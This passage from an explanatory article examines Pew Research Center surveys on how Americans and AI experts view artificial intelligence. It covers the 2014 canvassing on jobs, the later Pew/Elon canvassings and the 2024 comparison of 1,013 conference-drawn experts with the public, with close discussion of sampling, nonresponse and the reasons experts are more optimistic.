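Of the respondents, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected both equally. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Workers in 2015 had similarly expected machines to take over much of the work but their own jobs to survive.

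Among chatbot users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. For creativity, the figures were 43% and 22%. A person can find a chatbot useful at work and still expect AI to harm society, so rising use doesn't show that the public is becoming more favorable toward AI.

On the speed of progress, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The other 16% were not sure.

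Pew also repeated two questions about trust from August 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Underneath this modest change the parties had swapped places:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
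| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president. People asked about "the U.S. government" were probably judging whoever was in office as much as the government's ability to regulate AI, which helps to explain why the shift is larger for government than for companies. The parties hardly differed in their concern about AI itself. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* by SSRS, the company that conducts these surveys for Pew.

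### Loss of control and human extinction

None of the general AI questions that Pew has published from its June 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 surveys is about whether people could lose control of AI or whether AI could cause human extinction. Pew may have asked about these risks without publishing the questions. Both 2026 questionnaires mark some questions as "held", meaning that Pew has not released them with the rest, and Pew Research Center (2026) does not indicate what they cover.

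Two questions in the June 2025 survey used the word "control", but they were about people's own lives. 57% of respondents felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it was used, up from 55% in 2024. Someone annoyed by an AI summary in their search results could give both answers, so the 61% figure isn't evidence that people fear AI escaping human control.

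In the same survey, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Pew asked a random half of this group, 1,515 people, to give their main reason in their own words. Researchers sorted the replies and put 17% under concerns about human control of AI, with 9% mentioning AI taking over and 8% a lack of control. A larger share, 27%, mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or dependent.

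The 9% who mentioned AI taking over were a share of the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, so they make up about 5% of all adults. At least that many people worry about it. Respondents gave their main reason, and someone who wrote about laziness might also have said yes if Pew had asked directly about AI taking over. The wider control category also combines different worries. As an example of it, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) quoted a man in his sixties who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI but did not mention machines acting against people's wishes.

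### Other teams join in

By 2025 surveying on AI had spread well beyond Pew's internet and science teams. That September the social trends team surveyed 8,750 adults about AI at work (Pew Research Center, 2025). In October 2026 the politics team published *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which found that only 8% of adults were using chatbots to get election information. Most of these users had looked for information about candidates or issues. Pew's 2026 publications also covered data centres. More Americans thought these were bad than good for the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby, according to Pew's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*.

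In October 2025, Pew published a survey covering the United States and 24 other countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) noted in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the other countries than in the United States. The American part had a design weakness because Pew asked Americans in March whom they trusted to regulate AI, but asked in June how much they had heard about it and how they felt. Pew Research Center (2025) explained that it could not directly compare the two samples and therefore left the United States out of parts of the analysis. Each American figure is still usable by itself, but the survey cannot show whether Americans who had heard more about AI also trusted regulators more.

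In September 2026 Aaron Smith, the main author of the early automation reports, returned to AI with a study of simulated surveys, written with five co-authors. Some researchers now ask AI models to answer surveys as if they were particular people, which is much cheaper than recruiting a panel. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026) tested such "digital twins", each based on a profile of a person, against the opinions of real people. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

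*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that the simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Both faults would be serious in research on AI, where the main changes since 2023 have been between age groups and between parties. Pew has an interest in this result, since its own surveys are the expensive alternative. Two days earlier, it had restated its policy that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). But Pew is also well placed to run the test, because it already has the real answers to compare with the simulated ones.

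## How Pew has asked experts, from the 2014 canvassing to the 2024 survey

Pew has also asked people with some expertise in technology what they expect from AI. Until 2023 it did this by canvassing, Pew's word for sending a questionnaire to chosen people and publishing the views of whoever replies. In 2024 it tried a more systematic method, surveying people who had published or spoken at AI conferences and asking the public many of the same questions.

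### The 2014 canvassing on jobs

Pew ran the canvassings with the Imagining the Internet Center at Elon University in North Carolina. For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014), they invited more than 12,000 people, and 2,551 answered at least one of eight questions. (This is Janna Anderson, who directed the Elon centre, not Monica Anderson of Pew.) One question was whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 people who answered it, 48% thought they would and 52% thought they would not.

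The invitations went first to people Pew and Elon had identified in earlier rounds, either because others often quoted them on technology or because their past predictions had seemed insightful. They then went to several email lists for internet researchers and activists, and then to the internet team's own mailing list, which included people who simply followed technology closely. Only 19% of respondents called themselves research scientists, and a third chose "other". Pew had asked about their main interest in the internet, so even the scientists did not necessarily know much about AI or employment. Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* called the respondents "Internet experts and highly engaged netizens", which describes them better than "experts", the word Pew used when it reported the result.

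Pew Research Center called the exercise a "canvassing" because it was not a representative, randomised survey, and Smith and colleagues warned that the results could not be projected to anyone beyond the people who answered. The Associated Press repeated the warning in *US study* (2014). The even split among respondents therefore does not show that experts in general were evenly divided, and a different mailing list could have produced a result of 70 to 30 in either direction.

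The question also forced respondents to choose, with no "don't know" option, so a near-even split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from many people guessing. John Markoff, a science writer at the *New York Times*, complained in his reply that Pew had not allowed the answer he thought was right, "too hard to predict". Doug Hill, in *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (The Question Concerning Technology, 2014), pointed out that another respondent had made the same objection, and added that some respondents had no obvious expertise in the subject.

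The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Vint Cerf of Google argued that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone would have to make and service the new machines. Jari Arkko, an engineer at Ericsson, thought 12 years was too short for the machines to spread widely. Robert Cannon, an internet lawyer, expected everything that could be automated to be automated once it was cheap enough. Arkko and Cannon could both be right, since Arkko was talking about timing and Cannon about the eventual outcome, but a yes-or-no question with a deadline put them on opposite sides.

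### How the forecast turned out

Erik Sofge attacked the report that same month in Popular Science's *Sex Bots, Robo-Maids, and Other Sci-Fi Myths of the Coming Robot Economy* (2014). He called the debate about a robot economy "nothing more than a wild guess". He mainly argued that technology experts who don't build robots overlook cost, law and the slow replacement of existing machines. The average American car was over 11 years old, so even a perfect driverless car launched immediately would have taken more than a decade to replace most other cars.

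Sofge was right about the pace of robotics. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, but people still drove nearly all taxis and trucks. He did worse on software, because he thought it was a mistake to expect AI to analyse X-rays within 11 years, but by 2025 US regulators had authorised hundreds of AI programs for reading medical images.

The employment figures favour the 52%. American employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than at the start of 2014. Population growth alone does not explain the increase, because the share of adults in work also rose slightly. Unemployment fell from above 6% to between 4% and 5%, so the mass unemployment that some of the 48% feared had not happened by 2025.

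But these figures do not quite answer Pew's question, which was about the jobs that AI and robots themselves had displaced and created. Hiring in hospitals and restaurants could hide a net loss from automation. Official statistics could have settled a forecast of the 2025 unemployment rate, but they could not settle this one because nobody counts jobs by whether a machine created or destroyed them.

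### Later canvassings and Rainie's move to Elon

Pew and Elon University asked experts about AI several more times. In 2018, 63% of 979 respondents expected AI to leave most people better off by 2030. In 2021, 68% of 602 respondents thought that most AI systems would still not follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030. In a canvassing published in February 2023, 56% of 540 respondents thought that by 2035 machines would not be designed to let people easily control most decisions made with the machines' help. The questions and respondents changed each time, so the results do not show that experts became more pessimistic.

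The June 2023 report covered the best and worst changes that respondents expected by 2035. It was the 16th "Future of the Internet" canvassing by Pew and Elon, according to Pew's text, which Stephen's Lighthouse reposted in *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital* (2023). Of 305 respondents, 37% were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected, and 18% were more excited than concerned.

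Lee Rainie moved to Elon that year to direct the centre, which changed its name to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. According to his Elon biography, he had worked with the university since 2000, first by funding the research while at Pew and later by leading it jointly with Janna Anderson.

Pew's part in the canvassings ended in 2023, and the June report appears to have been the last joint one. In a 2025 report, the Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 49 reports from the partnership, from 2004 to 2023. By late 2023 the centre was conducting a canvassing by itself. It also paired the expert canvassing with a national opinion poll for the first time, according to its *Research methodologies* (2024), and hired the polling company Ipsos to run the poll. The series continues at Elon, where a canvassing published in April 2026 drew 386 responses, according to Elon News Network's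 *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026). Readers can mistake these later results for Pew's because the same two people lead the work.

### Comparing scientists with the public

Pew's own 2014 comparison of scientists and the public was a better model for studying experts. Pew surveyed about 2,000 adults and more than 3,700 scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The largest gap was on genetically modified food, which 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public considered safe to eat.

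Pew could draw scientists at random from the AAAS membership list. People who pay to join an association are not a cross-section of all scientists, but readers at least know which group the results describe. Most of the scientists also had no personal stake in GM crops. Pew had neither advantage with AI, because there is no membership list of AI experts and nearly everyone who qualifies as one works on the technology.

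### Finding 1,013 AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 members of the American Trends Panel with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October.

To find the experts, Pew chose 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024 and listed everyone who had presented or published at them. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the largest for machine learning research, to events on AI ethics, finance, health care and government. After removing people who lived abroad, the researchers had 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited them all. Few people replied at first, so Pew waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation and, after testing on 400 people whether payment would help, offered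 a $25 gift card. In the end, 12% of the people on the list took part.

That is a smaller share than answered the 2014 canvassing, but it is better evidence. Pew set the list by a rule before anyone replied, so readers can tell who is missing, and it checked that respondents worked on AI and lived in the United States. The survey excluded experts outside the country and people who work on AI but don't appear at conferences, probably including many engineers at companies that keep their research secret. Pew also did not draw names from ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine learning conferences, though many of their authors also publish at NeurIPS.

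Of the respondents, 74% were men and 50% were Asian. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% worked at a private company, and 40% were students. A doctoral student was a more typical respondent than a senior scientist at a leading AI company. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Brian Kennedy explained that the answers represent only the experts who responded. Pew could not weight the sample to match the field because no one knows the field's true makeup.

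Pew reported a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the 1,013 experts. That would be correct for a random sample of that size, but Pew invited everyone it could reach, and 88% of the people on its list are missing for reasons other than random selection. The margin does not measure how much their answers would have changed the results.

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts for about half an hour each. It chose roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. Black experts were 7 of the 30 interviewees but only 2% of those surveyed, too few to report separately. The interviews therefore include views that barely affect the survey percentages, but they don't show how common those views are.

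### What experts and the public expect

The table gives a selection of the results from Pew Research Center.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
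| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

The gap in optimism between experts and the public is just as wide when people who were unsure are excluded. On AI's effect on the country, 16% of the public and 6% of experts were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect.

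Majorities of both experts and the public worried more that government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Most experts (53%), like the public, lacked confidence that government would regulate AI effectively, and most people in both groups doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

The 2024 study came closer to catastrophic risk than anything Pew has published from its later general surveys. Pew asked how likely it was that AI would "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% said this was extremely or very likely and 32% said it was somewhat likely. Among experts, the figures were 20% and 30%, so half thought it at least somewhat likely. Pew did not define "major harm", so respondents may have had in mind anything from fatal car crashes to human extinction.

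Experts disagreed most clearly by gender. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI was likely to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points, compared with 10 points among the public. About 210 women answered, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in field may explain part of it, if women were more likely to study the social effects of AI and men more likely to build it. Pew did not publish results by field or conference, so this is a guess.

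### Why the experts are more optimistic

The low response rate cannot account for the whole gap. For the full list of experts to be as pessimistic as the public, only about 12% of nonrespondents could have been optimistic. That would make them gloomier about AI than the average American, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work on it. But nonresponse could quite possibly explain part of the gap. If a third of nonrespondents were optimistic, the figure for the full list would be about 36%, and the gap would shrink by half.

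The choice of experts affects the results more than the response rate does. In the June 2023 canvassing, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by two to one. Among the conference experts a year later, the excited outnumbered the concerned by three to one. Some of the contrast arises because the canvassing covered digital change in general, but it also included internet scholars, activists and writers, few of whom would have presented research at NeurIPS. It is therefore fair to say that experts are optimistic about AI only if "experts" means people who work on AI.

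Demographic differences explain part of the gap. If the expert sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have been optimistic instead of 56%. In the public survey, 31% of Asian adults, all of them English speakers, were optimistic, compared with 15% of white adults. If the public had the same racial makeup as the experts, about 24% would have been optimistic instead of 17%. Together these adjustments reduce the gap from 39 points to about 26. Age explains very little, since experts under 30 and over 45 gave nearly the same answers. Education might matter more, because 86% of the experts had postgraduate degrees, but Pew's report has no breakdown of the public's answers by education.

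Professional interest is harder to rule out as a reason for the experts' optimism. Experts at private companies were more optimistic than those at universities (63% to 55%), but the academics were still far more optimistic than the public. The gap was much wider when Pew asked about companies themselves. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

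However, comparing experts by employer cannot reveal an interest they all share. University researchers also depend on AI for grants and careers, and the students among them were presumably hoping for jobs in the field. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally but only 56% expected it to be good for the country, so at least 20% expected only the personal benefit. People who thought AI was harmful would also be less likely to enter the field, so some of the experts may have been optimistic about AI before they began working on it.

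Knowledge probably explains some of the differences on particular subjects. Experts were as pessimistic as the public about elections and much more pessimistic about truck drivers, which suggests they weren't simply promoting their field. Their answer about truck drivers fits their view of the technology, since 51% of experts thought AI would already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. Experts also had a broader idea of what AI is. While 79% of them thought Americans encountered it at least several times a day, only 27% of Americans thought they themselves did. When asked about "AI in daily life", experts may think of spam filters and medical scans as well as chatbots, while the public may not.

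Knowing how an AI system works is less helpful for predicting its effects on the economy or the country, and the experts' lead over the public in optimism was widest on such questions. Familiarity does not reliably make the public more enthusiastic either, as the growing concern among young adults shows. Pew could better separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest by adding a third group, such as computer scientists who do not work on AI. They would understand the technology better than most people do, and fewer of them than AI experts would depend on it for a living.
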